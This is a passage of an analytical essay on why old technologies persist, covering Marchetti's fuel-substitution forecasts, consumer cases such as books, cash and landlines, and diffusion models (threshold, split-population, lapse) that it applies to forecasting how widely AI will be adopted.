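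In Marchetti's model, every fuel except the newest has to disappear. One chart in his 1975 paper leaves out nuclear power and any later source, and the model ends with the United States running entirely on natural gas. Marchetti called this absurd and used it to argue that new sources were needed. The result could equally have been a reason to doubt that the old fuels would disappear.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic examined about 300 past cases and found that the model fit them consistently well. When they fitted the world model to the years 1900–1920 alone, it tracked each fuel's share for the next fifty years, through a depression and a world war. By the end, its error for natural gas was about 7 percentage points. A new fuel took about 100 years to grow from 1% to 50% of world energy, which corresponds to a k of 0.046 a year.

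In 1979, they projected that over the next fifty years coal would be phased out fairly rapidly and natural gas would become dominant. Wood use would continue to fall towards zero, and solar power, geothermal energy and fusion would stay negligible. Nuclear power was too new for the model to estimate how fast it would spread, so they assumed it would supply 6% of world energy in 2000, a cautious figure given the construction plans of the time.

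*Energy scenarios* (Devezas, LePoire and colleagues, 2008) compares Marchetti's projections for oil, gas and coal with their actual shares at the end of the century. The table adds nuclear power and the 2024 shares reported by the Institute for Energy Research, an American think tank.

| Fuel | Projected share, about 2000 | Actual share, about 2000 | Actual share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | 25% | 37% | 34% |
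| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% | 25% |
| Coal | 10% | about 25% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 6% | 6–7% | 5% |

Most of the error in the gas forecast came from the errors in the coal and oil forecasts. The model put coal and oil on fixed declining paths, and nuclear power was still small, so the remaining share went to gas, the oldest fuel still growing. The projections for single countries went wrong in the same way. Marchetti and Nakicenovic wrote that oil would virtually disappear from West Germany's energy supply by 2000, but it was still Germany's largest source of energy that year.

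Nuclear power tests the premise that a technology with a few percent of the market goes on to take the rest. A logistic curve through 1% in 1972 and 6% in 2000 reaches 25% in 2025. The actual share in 2025 was 5.2%, according to DieselNet's *Energy Institute releases 2026 Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The 6% figure for 2000 was close to the actual share, but it was an input to the model rather than a prediction. Accidents, construction costs and public opposition held nuclear power back, and the model does not account for such influences.

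The forecast for solar power was much better. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected it to remain negligible until about 2030, and in 2025 it supplied 1.7% of world energy, even after growing by 30% in a year. Modis points out that a later version of Marchetti's chart, from 1987, showed a new source, solar power and fusion combined, reaching 1% in the mid-2020s.

Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no figures for fuel wood after 1950 and assumed that its use was too small to matter. The energy historian Vaclav Smil estimates that wood, charcoal, crop residues and dung supplied about a quarter of the world's energy in 1950. In the 2010s these fuels still supplied about 40 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year, more than in 1900. That is equal to about 6% or 7% of the energy in the standard statistics, which mostly leave them out. About two billion people still cook with wood and other polluting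 fuels, mainly because cleaner ones are too expensive or unavailable where they live. Smil writes in Scientific American's *A Global Transition to Renewable Energy Will Take Many Decades* that the nineteenth century, which most people think of as the age of coal, ran mainly on wood, charcoal and crop residues.

Smil was among the first to argue that Marchetti was wrong to treat the energy system as immune to outside influence. Devezas and colleagues quote him as writing that many forces "began reshaping the system on a massive scale" after 1973. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had concluded that the oil price rises of that period would not change the rates of substitution. But oil supplied 61% of the growth in world energy between 1966 and 1975 and much less over the next decade, according to Ember's *Energy Institute Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). Between 1996 and 2005, coal, whose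 resurgence Marchetti had called improbable, became the main source of growth as China industrialised.

The departures from the model started before he published it. Modis dates the first ones, in coal and gas, to the mid-1960s, and reports that supporters of the model dismissed them for years as temporary. IIASA was still publishing an unchanged version in 2002.

Researchers who wanted to keep the model then redefined the competing energy sources. Devezas and colleagues merged oil with natural gas, because companies extract and transport them in similar ways, and counted energy saved through efficiency as a competing source. Modis merged oil with coal, because both pollute heavily. With each grouping, the data again followed fairly smooth logistic curves. But a good fit is weak evidence that old technologies disappear if forecasters can choose the categories after seeing the data. Forecasters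 of AI at work also have to choose categories, since AI may take work from employees, contractors or older software.

### Falling share and falling use

An old technology can lose market share for decades while people use more of it every year. Marchetti wrote that phasing out a fuel "does not necessarily mean reduced production".

The amount of an old fuel in use is its share multiplied by total energy use. In the decline phase, a fuel with share s loses share at a rate of k(1 − s) a year. If total energy use grows at a rate g, use of the old fuel grows at g − k(1 − s), which is positive as long as s is greater than 1 − g/k. With k at 0.046 and total energy use growing at 2% a year, the long-run rate that Marchetti used, the threshold is 57%. Use of a fuel that starts its decline with 70% of the market will therefore keep growing until its share falls to that level. If total energy use grows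 at 3% a year, the threshold is 35%.

The formula implies that coal use should be shrinking by about 1.6% a year, given coal's present 28% share and total energy use growing by 1.7%. Instead, it grew by 0.7% in 2025 to a record 166 exajoules, according to *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source of new* (Evans and Nam, 2026). That is 2.8% above its 2014 level, which had looked like a possible peak. Coal's share still fell by about 0.3 percentage points because total energy use grew faster. Every other major source also reached a record in 2025.

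Modis made a similar error in a newer forecast. Using data to 2020, he expected coal use to fall to 157 exajoules by 2025, about 5% below the real figure. His solar forecast of 26 exajoules was close. He counted each unit of solar electricity as the fuel a power station would have burned to produce it, which puts actual 2025 output at about 25 exajoules if the station is 40% efficient. In this case the model forecast the growth of the new technology better than the decline of the old one. MacRae's tests gave weak evidence of the same pattern for market shares.

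These figures probably overstate how much the world depends on fossil fuels. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts fossil fuels at 86% of total energy supply. It counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas, about two-thirds of which is lost as heat, but only the electricity that wind and solar power produce. Marchetti and Nakicenovic converted nuclear electricity into the fuel it replaced, at 33% efficiency. Doing the same for wind, solar and hydroelectric power raises solar's share from 1.7% to about 4.5% and lowers coal's from 28% to about 25%. On either measure, coal's share is more than twice what the model gave for 2000.

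The International Energy Agency expects coal use to plateau and then decline slowly up to 2030, according to *Global coal demand hits record high, says IEA* (The Financial Express, 2025).

The same arithmetic applies to work. If demand for translation doubled while AI's share of it rose from zero to 40%, human translators would handle 20% more text than before. A forecast that AI will take a large share of a task therefore doesn't imply that fewer people will do it by hand.

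### Horses, books, payments, telephones and radio

Energy statistics measure quantities of fuel, so we can learn little from them about individual people who keep using an old technology. Consumer technologies are a closer comparison to AI. The figures in the table are American, except for the British forecast about cheques.

| Technology | High point | Recent level | Forecast of its end |
|---|---|---|---|
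| Horses and mules on farms | about 26 million (around 1918) | about 3 million (1960, the end of the regular count) | None with a well-known date |
| Printed books | about 840 million copies a year (2021) | about 780 million (2024) | 2010: no longer the main format by 2015 |
| Cash | about 40% of consumer payments (2012, an early survey) | 14% (2024) | "Cashless society", usually undated |
| Cheques | about 50 billion a year (mid-1990s) | about 11 billion (2021) | 2009: British cheques to end in 2018 |
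| Fixed telephones | about 95% of adults had one at home (2003) | just under a quarter (2023) | 2009: last American line to go in 2025 |
| Broadcast radio | 92% of people listened each week (2009) | 82% (2022) | 1949: national networks gone by 1952 |

#### Horses

Farm horses lasted because early tractors could not do all of the horses' work. A tractor of 1915 could pull a plough but could not weed between rows of growing corn or cotton, so a farmer who bought one often kept a team of horses too. Horses also ate feed grown on the farm, which mattered to farmers with little cash. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), by the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri, attributes the slow spread of tractors mainly to the limited quality of the early machines and to low farm wages, which made it cheap to keep using horses and hired men. In this account, most farmers were waiting for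 a tractor that was worth the money rather than resisting the technology, and they bought one when machines improved and wages rose.

Americans still own more than 6 million horses, according to the American Horse Council, but nearly all are for riding, racing and showing. The main group that still farms with horses is the Amish, whose churches restrict the use of tractors in the fields. Their population is growing and now exceeds 400,000. A 1930 survey of farms without tractors would have grouped the Amish, who never switched because of religious rules, with farmers who switched later, most of whom were waiting because of cost.

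#### Books

Printed books have hardly declined. In 2010 Nicholas Negroponte, a founder of the MIT Media Lab, told a conference that e-books would replace them as the dominant format within five years. E-book sales were multiplying every year at the time, so the forecast was a reasonable extrapolation. But the e-book share of American trade publishers' revenue peaked at between a fifth and a quarter around 2013 and later fell to not much more than a tenth. Even the lower share is well above the few percent after which Fisher and Pry expected a substitution to continue to completion.

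Printed books seem to have stayed in use mainly because many readers prefer them. In a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, 32% of American adults had read only printed books in the past year, 33% had read both printed and digital ones, and 9% had read only digital ones. Price also mattered, because large publishers regained control of their e-book prices around 2014 and raised them. A printed book needs no device, can be resold and makes a better present. E-books took over much of the market in some genres, such as romance, whose readers get through many novels quickly.

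#### Cash and cheques

Most Americans still use cash, although it has lost most of its share of payments. In the Federal Reserve's annual survey of consumer payments, cash accounted for 14% of payments in 2024, but about four in five people had used it in the previous month. They use it for small purchases, to pay friends, and as a backup when cards fail. About 4% of American households have no bank account, and New Jersey and New York City require shops to accept cash. The value of dollar notes in circulation has roughly tripled since 2007, to more than $2 trillion, because people in many countries hold them as savings.

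Bankers in the 1960s forecast a "checkless society", but Americans then wrote more cheques every year for about three decades. Use has since fallen by more than three-quarters. The remaining cheques are mostly large, averaging more than $2,000 in 2021, and many are payments between businesses or from tenants to landlords.

In 2009 the Payments Council, the industry body that ran Britain's payment systems, announced that it would close the cheque clearing system in October 2018. Charities and groups representing older people objected that their members had no suitable alternative. A parliamentary committee took up the complaint, and the council withdrew the plan in 2011. Cheque use kept falling, roughly as forecast, but people who still depended on cheques had enough political influence to keep the system open.

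#### Fixed telephones

*The Economist* wrote in 2009 that if Americans kept giving up landlines at the same rate, the last one would be disconnected in 2025. Americans kept giving them up quickly, but in 2023 just under a quarter of adults still had a landline at home, according to the government's National Health Interview Survey.

Some people keep a landline because they live where mobile coverage is poor. Others have an alarm or medical device that uses the line, or want a telephone that works in a power cut, as traditional copper lines do. Regulation also keeps landlines in use. In 2024 California's utilities commission rejected AT&T's request to end its obligation to offer basic telephone service to anyone in its territory who asks for it. In Britain, BT postponed the end of its old telephone network from 2025 to January 2027, largely because of concern for people whose emergency alarms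 depend on it.

#### Radio

Radio survived television by changing its purpose. In 1949 Merlin Aylesworth, a former president of the radio network NBC, predicted that television would wipe out network radio within three years. The decline took longer, but the national networks' evening drama and comedy lost their audience to television during the 1950s and had almost vanished by the early 1960s. Recorded music on local stations replaced these shows, and people listened in cars and on cheap portable sets, where television could not compete. The United States had about 3,000 radio stations in 1950 and has about 15,000 now.

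Aylesworth's forecast shows how much the result depends on what the forecaster counts. Counting households that gathered round a radio in the evening would show near-total replacement, while counting weekly listeners would show almost none. Results could differ in the same way for a profession such as accountancy, if clients stop paying accountants to prepare tax returns and start paying them to check returns prepared by AI.

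### Where replacement was nearly total

Open-hearth furnaces made about nine-tenths of American steel in the mid-1950s. The basic oxygen furnace, which an Austrian steelworks introduced in 1952, made a batch in about 40 minutes, while an open-hearth furnace took eight hours or more. American mills had closed their last open-hearth furnaces by the early 1990s.

In 1975 Marchetti plotted the replacement of open-hearth furnaces in Japan, the United States, West Germany and the Soviet Union, and remarked that the same law seemed to hold in a socialist economy. But in 1990 the Soviet Union still made about half of its steel in open-hearth furnaces, compared with a few percent in the United States. Soviet mills, unlike American ones, did not have to compete with cheaper steel, so they could keep their old equipment running.

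Telegrams and photographic film came close to disappearing. Western Union carried about 200 million telegrams in 1929 and about 20,000 in 2005, and it ended the service in January 2006. Worldwide demand for colour film peaked around 2000 and fell by more than 90% over the next ten years.

Printed encyclopaedias, unlike most printed books, were replaced almost entirely. *Encyclopædia Britannica* sold about 120,000 sets in the United States in 1990 and stopped printing in 2012. People bought encyclopaedias to look things up, and a search engine does that faster and for free. Readers gain much less from switching to a novel on a screen, because the text is the same.

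In the cases of near-total replacement, as with farm horses, the new technology eventually did the whole job better, including the parts that had kept people using the old one. Photographers who switched to digital cameras gave up very little that most film users cared about, whereas people who give up cash lose a means of payment that works without a bank, a battery or a network.

A steel company that kept an outdated furnace lost money on every tonne, and its competitors could put it out of business. A reader who prefers paper pays a few dollars more and faces no such pressure. On this evidence, firms in competitive markets should have fewer permanent holdouts than households, with public bodies and protected industries somewhere in between.

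The old technology may also depend on a system that needs many users. Printed books are easy to keep using because they work whether or not anyone else reads on paper. Telegrams, however, needed offices and messengers, and film needed laboratories to develop it. As users left, the cost for each remaining user rose until the suppliers closed, and people who wanted to stay had to switch. Cheques and landlines have the same weakness, which is why their survival depends so much on regulators. The number of AI holdouts will also depend partly on other people's choices. People can always write their own letters, but they can speak to a human at the bank only if the bank still employs one.

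| Condition | Favours survival | Favours near-total replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The old technology still does some of them better | The new technology does all of them better |
| Who decides | Individuals who can follow their taste | Firms that lose money by waiting |
| Support | Works alone, or the law protects it | Needs a network that shrinks with its users |
| New role | Available, as for radio in cars | None |

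These conditions come from about a dozen cases, and I have no independent set on which to test them.

### How common survival is

Printed books and radio are familiar examples because they lasted. People who argue that old technologies survive rarely mention the thousands of products that disappeared, such as carbon paper and the slide rule. Telegrams and film are just as familiar as books and radio because their end was dramatic. These familiar examples don't show what proportion of old technologies last.

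MacRae found that data series on technologies in decline are rarer than series on new ones. Statisticians tend to stop counting an old technology once it seems unimportant, as the Department of Agriculture did with horses in 1960. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had no figures for wood after 1950 for a similar reason, so their model could not account for the billions of people still burning it.

In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that most histories of technology are really histories of invention. They place each technology at the date it was new, although its heaviest use often came decades later. The German army, for example, used more horses in the Second World War than in the First, though these histories place the horse in the nineteenth century and the tank and the rocket in the twentieth. His other examples include bicycles, sewing machines and corrugated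 iron, which matter most in poor countries that histories of invention rarely mention. He proposes that historians study what people use, including how they maintain and adapt it.

Edgerton also warns against judging a technology's importance by how widely people use it. He argues that the better measure is the difference between that technology and the best alternative. Continued use of an old technology is therefore not necessarily a reason to dismiss a new one. Many people may keep using the old one when switching would bring them only a small benefit, and their number is then little evidence of how much the new one has changed everyone else's work.

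Defenders of the substitution model have replied that old technologies persist only because substitution is slow. Devezas and colleagues make this argument against Smil. They accept that fuel shares had stopped changing but call this "probably a transitory phenomenon", since fossil fuels will eventually run out and alternatives are growing. They may be right about coal. But they give no date, so no amount of persistence could refute their argument, and about a quarter of a century after the period they examined, the shares of oil, gas and coal are still within a few points of those they reported. A forecast for 2035 has to count the people who will still be using the old technology that year, even if all of them would switch by 2100.

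A proper base rate for the survival of old technologies would need a list drawn up before the outcome was known. A researcher could take every machine and appliance in a 1950 mail-order catalogue and find out how many people use each one today. The result would depend heavily on the definition of survival. If a single user is enough, the horse-drawn plough has survived. If the threshold is 10% of people or of uses, cash, landlines, radio and printed books qualify, but cheques do not, since they made up about 5% of American non-cash payments in 2021. A forecaster who cites history as evidence that some people will never adopt AI should say which threshold the historical cases had to meet and apply the same one to AI.

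## Modelling people who adopt late, never adopt or stop

The logistic and Bass equations leave out people who never adopt. They also assume that everyone who will adopt but hasn't yet is equally likely to be next, and that nobody stops after adopting. Economists, statisticians and marketing researchers have developed four kinds of model that relax these assumptions.

| Model | How people differ | What the forecaster supplies | Long-run level |
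|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | In what they gain | The spread of gains and the path of costs | The share whose gain exceeds the final cost |
| Two-segment | In how fast they adopt and whom they copy | The size and speed of each segment | All eventual adopters |
| Split-population | Some will never adopt | The shape of the curve for those who will | The share that will ever adopt |
| Lapse | Users can stop | The rates of joining and leaving | A balance between the two rates |

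### Adopting when the gain passes the cost

Two American inventors patented mechanical reapers, horse-drawn machines for cutting grain, in 1833 and 1834, but farmers did not buy many until the mid-1850s. The traditional explanation was the Crimean War, which cut off Russian grain and raised wheat prices. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the economist Paul David proposed in the 1960s that farmers had waited because most farms were too small for a reaper to pay for itself.

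A reaper costs about the same each year however much grain a farm grows, while the labour it saves rises with the acreage. The break-even size g* and the share of farms that adopt, A, are therefore:

$$g^* = \frac{C}{w\,d}, \qquad A(t) = 1 - G(g^*(t))$$

C is the yearly cost of owning a reaper, w is a day's wage, d is the days of labour a reaper saves per acre, and G(g) is the share of farms with less than g acres of grain. David estimated that the break-even size fell from about 46 acres around 1850 to about 35 acres a few years later, after wages had risen relative to the price of reapers. Over the same decade, the average Illinois farm grew from about 25 acres of grain to about 30.

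David compared the break-even size with the average farm, which shows the direction of change, but the number of farms that would buy a reaper also depends on how much farm sizes vary. Suppose sizes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of those logarithms is 0.6. If the average is 25 acres and the break-even size is 46.5 acres, a reaper is profitable on 9% of farms. If the break-even size falls to 35.1 acres, the share rises to 19%. If the average then also rises to 30 acres, the share reaches 29%.

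Farmers in this model don't copy their neighbours, but adoption still follows an S-curve if the break-even size falls steadily. It first falls below the size of a few very large farms, then the many medium-sized ones, and finally the smallest. A good fit to an S-curve is therefore not evidence that a technology spreads by imitation. In 1979 the economist Stephen Davies applied the same idea to industrial processes in Britain, using firm size instead of acreage and letting the break-even point differ between firms.

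In this model, a holdout is someone whose gain from AI is still below its cost. For a worker who values an hour at $30, a $20 monthly subscription is worth buying only if it saves more than 40 minutes a month after subtracting the time spent checking the output. The same worker may adopt when the price falls or the tool improves, so the model has no permanent refusers.

The gain and the cost are harder to estimate than the formula suggests. In *Beyond the Threshold*, Olmstead and Rhode (1995) found surprisingly many small farms in their data on buyers of early reapers. Farmers hired out reaping services and shared machines, so a farm did not need enough acreage to justify buying its own. Small firms can similarly get AI through accounting software they already pay for.

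Adoption can also change the trait that determines the gain. In *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture*, Olmstead and Rhode jointly estimated how farm size and tractor adoption affected each other. They found that larger farms were more likely to adopt tractors and that adopting a tractor made farms larger. A forecaster who measured farm sizes before tractors arrived would have set the ceiling too low, because adoption pushed some farms past the break-even size.

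### Two segments and the dip between them

Marketing researchers rarely know what each customer gains, so some divide buyers by how they decide. Van den Bulte and Joshi (2006), in *New Product Diffusion with Influentials and Imitators*, use two segments. Influentials keep up with new developments and do not copy imitators, while imitators may copy both groups:

$$h_1 = p_1 + q_1F_1, \qquad h_2 = p_2 + q_2[wF_1 + (1-w)F_2], \qquad F = \theta F_1 + (1-\theta)F_2$$

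Here h₁ and h₂ are the adoption rates among non-users in the two segments, and F₁ and F₂ are the fractions of each segment that have adopted. The share of influentials among eventual adopters is θ, and w is the weight that imitators give to influentials rather than to each other. The coefficients p and q have the same meaning as in the Bass model.

When w is small, sales can fall and then recover. In one of Van den Bulte and Joshi's examples, 15% of eventual buyers are influentials who adopt at a rate of 0.25 a year regardless of what others do. The other 85% adopt only by imitation, with q₂ at 0.4 and w at 0.01. In the first year, 3.4% of eventual buyers adopt. In the fifth, only 2.0% do, because fewer influentials are left to adopt and the imitators have hardly started. Annual adoption passes its first-year level in the ninth year and peaks above 8% in about the fourteenth.

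In the first five years of these data, 12% of eventual buyers adopt, and fewer join each year. A yearly decline in new buyers usually suggests that a market is nearly full, but a forecaster who assumed that here would underestimate the eventual number of buyers by a factor of about eight.

The consultant Geoffrey Moore called this gap the chasm and placed it at about 16% of the population. He thought communication between early and mainstream buyers broke down completely. In *Riding the Saddle*, Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002) simulated markets with different amounts of communication between the two groups. More than half of the simulated products had a dip when the groups communicated little, and fewer than 5% did when the influence between groups was almost as strong as the influence within them. They also found dips in half of 32 new American product markets.

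Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues (2006), in *Blazing Saddles*, fitted a two-segment model to American sales of seven electronic products. It reproduced the drop in sales of personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. For CD players and answering machines it produced only a delay, and mobile phones had no clear dip. Sales of three products had not yet peaked, so the researchers could not estimate their market sizes reliably and set them by hand. Like other flexible models, this one therefore estimates the ceiling least reliably before sales peak, when forecasters most need the estimate.

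A dip does not prove that there are two segments. *Getting a grip on the saddle* (2011), a study of ten products in 19 countries, found that dips were fairly common and tested three possible causes, which were a gap between segments, business cycles and technological cycles. An expiring rebate can also cause a dip, as in the simulations of home solar panels.

Van den Bulte and Joshi show how much the choice of model can change the estimated ceiling on adoption. Their data cover 125 doctors in the American Midwest, 109 of whom adopted the antibiotic tetracycline within 17 months in the 1950s. The Bass model puts the ceiling at about 112 doctors, just above the number who had already adopted, and the two-segment model puts it at 127. The second estimate is slightly too high, since the study included only 125 doctors, but it treats the 16 who hadn't adopted as slow rather than as people who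 never will.

In the two-segment fit, 81% of the doctors decided independently. All the imitators had adopted by the eleventh month, so the quarter of doctors who had not yet adopted were independents. The original researchers, who asked doctors about their contacts, had also found that the last to adopt had few ties to their colleagues. A campaign to reach late adopters through their friends would have failed with these doctors.

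This mixture is also another possible explanation for why estimates of the Bass model drift. When imitators adopt faster than independents, independents make up a growing share of the remaining non-users. A forecaster who fits one segment to such data will see p rise and q fall as new data arrive, the pattern Van den Bulte and Lilien measured.

Across 33 data series, including music CDs, medical scanners and home appliances, the two-segment model fitted better than the Bass model. It fitted about as well as a model in which p and q vary smoothly from person to person, so sales totals can't show whether buyers form two groups.

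### A share that will never adopt

Both segments in these models eventually adopt in full. The split-population model adds people who never will:

$$S(t) = (1 - c) + c\,S_0(t)$$

S(t) is the share of the population that has not adopted by time t, and c is the share that will ever adopt. S₀(t) is the fraction of those eventual adopters who have not done so yet. S₀(t) falls from 1 to 0, so S(t) falls from 1 to 1 − c and stays there. Medical statisticians used models of this kind to estimate how many cancer patients were cured, and criminologists used them to study released prisoners, some of whom never reoffend.

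The forecaster needs to know when each person adopted, or that they had not adopted by the time the data ended, T, and has to choose a shape for S₀. The forecaster then finds the values of c and of the speed that make the data most likely. Because the data don't show whether someone who hasn't adopted by T will do so later or never, that person contributes (1 − c) + cS₀(T) to the likelihood, which is the chance that they will never adopt plus the chance that they will adopt after T.

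Rajiv Sinha and Murali Chandrashekaran brought the model to the study of innovations in 1992, using it to study how American banks adopted cash machines. They let a bank's characteristics affect whether it would ever install cash machines separately from how soon it would do so. An ordinary adoption model would have treated a bank that would never install them as a very slow adopter. Like earlier researchers, they found that differences between banks, including size, strongly affected adoption.

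Modelling non-adoption requires data that includes non-adopters. Studies limited to adopters can explain only the timing of adoption, because everyone in them has adopted. *A model of market entry in an emerging technology market*, a later study of the same market by Sinha and Noble, followed more than 3,500 banks, including ones that did not enter.

The share that will never adopt may also depend on how the technology spreads. *Influence of Luddism on innovation diffusion* (Mellor, Mobilia and colleagues, 2015) extends the Bass model to include people who permanently reject an innovation when they see others adopting it quickly. In this model, an innovation with a higher adoption rate spreads faster but stops at a much lower level. This is a mathematical result without data behind it, but it implies that a forecaster can't always estimate c first and the speed afterwards.

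### Why the adoption rate falls when nobody changes

A mixture of fast and slow adopters can look like a population that is losing interest. Suppose 60% of people adopt a technology at 40% a year and the other 40% adopt at 5% a year. The table gives the non-users in each group as a share of the whole population at the start of each year.

| Year | Fast non-users | Slow non-users | Adoption rate among all non-users |
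|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 26% |
| 2 | 36.0% | 38.0% | 22% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 36.1% | 18% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 34.3% | 15% |

In the first year, 40% of the fast group and 5% of the slow group adopt, which is 24% plus 2%, or 26%, of the population. In the second year, the same rates apply to the remaining 74%, and 14.4% plus 1.9% of the population adopt. That is 16.3 out of 74, or 22%. The overall rate falls even though nobody has become more reluctant, because fast adopters leave the pool sooner and make up a smaller share of the people who remain.

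In this example, all the remaining non-users will adopt, but the number of non-users in the slow group takes about 14 years to halve. A forecaster who sees the rate fall from 26% to 15% might wrongly conclude that opposition is growing or that these people will never adopt.

The reverse mistake is just as easy. Suppose instead that 72% of people adopt at 36% a year and the other 28% never do.

| Year | Adoption with a slow group | Adoption with a group that never adopts |
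|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 25.9% |
| 2 | 42.3% | 42.5% |
| 3 | 52.7% | 53.1% |
| 4 | 59.6% | 59.9% |
| 6 | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| 10 | 75.7% | 71.2% |
| 20 | 85.7% | 72.0% |

The two populations are never more than half a point apart in the first four years. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 2.8 points at these levels, and the gap does not exceed that until the ninth year. After twenty years, the gap is almost 14 points. A split-population model fitted to the first four years would give a precise-looking estimate that 28% of people will never adopt, even if the true share were zero.

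The estimate of c depends on the shape the forecaster chose for S₀. If eventual adopters switch at a constant rate, a split-population model can fit a falling overall adoption rate only if some people never adopt. If S₀ has a long tail, the model can fit the same data with c at 100%, meaning that everyone eventually adopts.

### Data that separate slow from never

Since early totals can't settle the matter, a forecaster needs other information about the people who have not adopted.

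The reasons non-users give are the easiest evidence to collect on whether they will adopt later. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) asked scientists who did not regularly use AI tools for programming to explain why in their own words. Someone who cites price or poor results may adopt if the price falls or the results improve, while a person with a moral or religious objection is more likely to hold out. But people's reasons can change, as they did for most farmers who at first kept horses instead of switching to tractors.

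Repeated interviews with the same people show whether non-users later adopt. Of 400 people in the example above who still have not adopted after ten years, about 22 would adopt in the following year if the population includes a slow group, compared with about 4 if it includes a group that never adopts. That difference is much easier to detect than a gap between two national surveys, which each include hundreds of people who adopted long ago. Interviews also record traits such as age or occupation. If the adoption rate is steady within each occupation while the national rate falls, the fall comes from the changing mix of non-users and not from changes in people's attitudes.

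A price change can help distinguish slow adopters from people who will never adopt. If a price cut doubled the slow group's rate to 10%, about 40 of the 400 would adopt instead of 22, whereas people who will never adopt would not respond. Whether the cut also raises the ceiling depends on the model. Langrené and colleagues describe a well-known extension of the Bass model in which a price change multiplies the adoption rate, so a cut brings purchases forward without adding buyers, whereas in a threshold model it adds buyers permanently. To tell which model fits, the forecaster has to watch adoption long enough after the cut to see whether it settles at a higher level or returns to the old path.

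Even the best data can only show that people have not adopted at the prices and quality they have seen so far, so "never" in a split-population model means never under those conditions.

### Users who stop

All the models so far count a person as an adopter for good. If users can leave, adoption can level off well below 100% even when nobody is a permanent holdout. In the simplest version, a fraction j of non-users starts each year and a fraction ℓ of users stops:

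$$A_{t+1} = A_t + j(1 - A_t) - \ell A_t, \qquad A^* = \frac{j}{j + \ell}$$

A* is the adoption level at which as many people start as stop. If 30% of non-users start each year and 10% of users stop, adoption settles at 0.3/0.4, or 75%. At that point, 7.5% of the population starts each year and 7.5% stops.

With these rates, 97% of people have used the technology at least once after ten years, but only about 75% currently use it. Nearly all the rest are lapsed users, and a forecaster who treated them as people who had never tried it would misjudge what might persuade them to use it.

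The rates can't be worked out from the long-run level alone. If only 15% of non-users started and 5% of users stopped each year, adoption would also settle at 75%, but more slowly and with half the turnover. This matters to a company selling AI subscriptions, because halving the rate at which users stop in the first case would raise the long-run level to 86%.

Imitation makes lapses more costly, since people who leave also stop attracting others. In Langrené and colleagues' version of the Bass model with a leaving rate μ, adoption as a share of potential users, a, settles where

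$$(1 - a)(p + qa) = \mu a$$

With p at 0.02 and q at 0.4, adoption settles at 77% if 10% of users leave each year and at 54% if 20% do. If p is zero, so that people adopt only by imitation, it settles at 1 − μ/q, and the technology dies out if μ is at least q.

The weak point of the lapse model is its assumption that people who have stopped using a technology are as likely to adopt it as people who have never tried it. Someone who gave up on a chatbot might be harder to win back, or might be easier because they already know how it works. The rates of joining and leaving may also change over time. *Thermodynamics of Innovation* (2025) models the two rates separately, with joining slowing as the novelty fades and leaving settling into a stable pattern. This is more realistic, but there are more parameters to estimate.

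Separate surveys can't show the rates at which people start and stop using AI, because they measure only the net change. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026) reports surveys of developers at Apuliasoft, an Italian software company, in August 2024 and February 2025. All 27 respondents to the first survey had used generative AI. Only 17 people answered the second, and both surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not compare each person's answers over time. They attribute the drop in responses mainly to survey fatigue, which is plausible, but people who had lost interest in AI may also have been less willing to answer.

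### Ceilings that move

The reaper example already contains a moving ceiling. The share of farms on which a reaper paid rose from 9% to 29% as wages and farm sizes changed. In 1978 the marketing researchers Vijay Mahajan and Robert Peterson built this into the diffusion model by replacing the fixed ceiling with one that depends on outside conditions such as the size of the population:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = (p + qA)\,[L(t) - A]$$

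The forecaster has to say what L(t), the ceiling at time t, depends on. For AI, candidates include the price, the range of tasks the tools can do and the number of jobs that involve those tasks.

Suppose the ceiling on adoption starts at 40% and rises by 3 points a year as the tools improve, while non-users below the ceiling adopt at a constant rate of 50% a year. After a few years, adoption is about 6 points below the ceiling and also rises by 3 points a year. A survey would show steady growth with no sign of levelling off, and the pace of growth would depend entirely on how fast the tools improve. A fixed ceiling fitted to these data would soon be out of date. If the tools stopped improving, adoption would rise by only about 6 more points.

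Awareness can also change the ceiling on adoption. Govindarajan and Ramaswamy (1990), in *Discontinuous Innovation Diffusion Analysis*, describe a model in which the market includes only people who know about the product. Advertising and word of mouth add people to the market, and people leave it when they forget about the product.

A technology's ceiling may also depend on other technologies. In *Toward a new AI winter?*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) simulate a network of ten technologies, each growing logistically towards its own ceiling, or market capacity. A technology's ceiling rises when related technologies are more developed than it is, and never falls. In the simulations, technologies that grow quickly but gain little from each other stall sooner and at a lower level than those that grow slowly but gain a lot. An AI writing tool could similarly stall until better document software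 or company databases gave it more uses.

A model with a moving ceiling can explain any data, because whenever adoption exceeds the forecast, the forecaster can say that the ceiling has risen. Estimated ceilings also tend to rise as observed adoption rises. The forecaster therefore needs an independent measure of what moves the ceiling, such as a price series, and has to state how it affects the ceiling before seeing the next survey. Ceilings can also fall, for example when a company raises prices or withdraws a free version, and then some users will leave.

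### Skill loss and the way back

The lapse model assumes that people can return to the old way without penalty. Several theoretical papers from 2026 drop this assumption, because people who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) models people who each work either alone or with AI. The benefit of working alone is proportional to a person's skill, which grows with practice and decays while they use AI. Working with AI gives everyone the same benefit, which shrinks as more people use it because AI-assisted work tends to look alike. From time to time, people compare their results with someone else's and tend to copy whoever does better.

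If the effect of skill loss is stronger than the penalty, the same population can settle at either low use with high average skill or high use with low average skill. In one example, an expert's unaided work is worth 1 and the penalty reaches 0.25 if everyone uses AI. As the benefit of AI rises slowly, use stays low until the benefit reaches about 0.93 and then jumps. If the benefit later declines, use stays high until the benefit falls to about 0.33. Between those two values, the level of use depends on whether it was low or high before.

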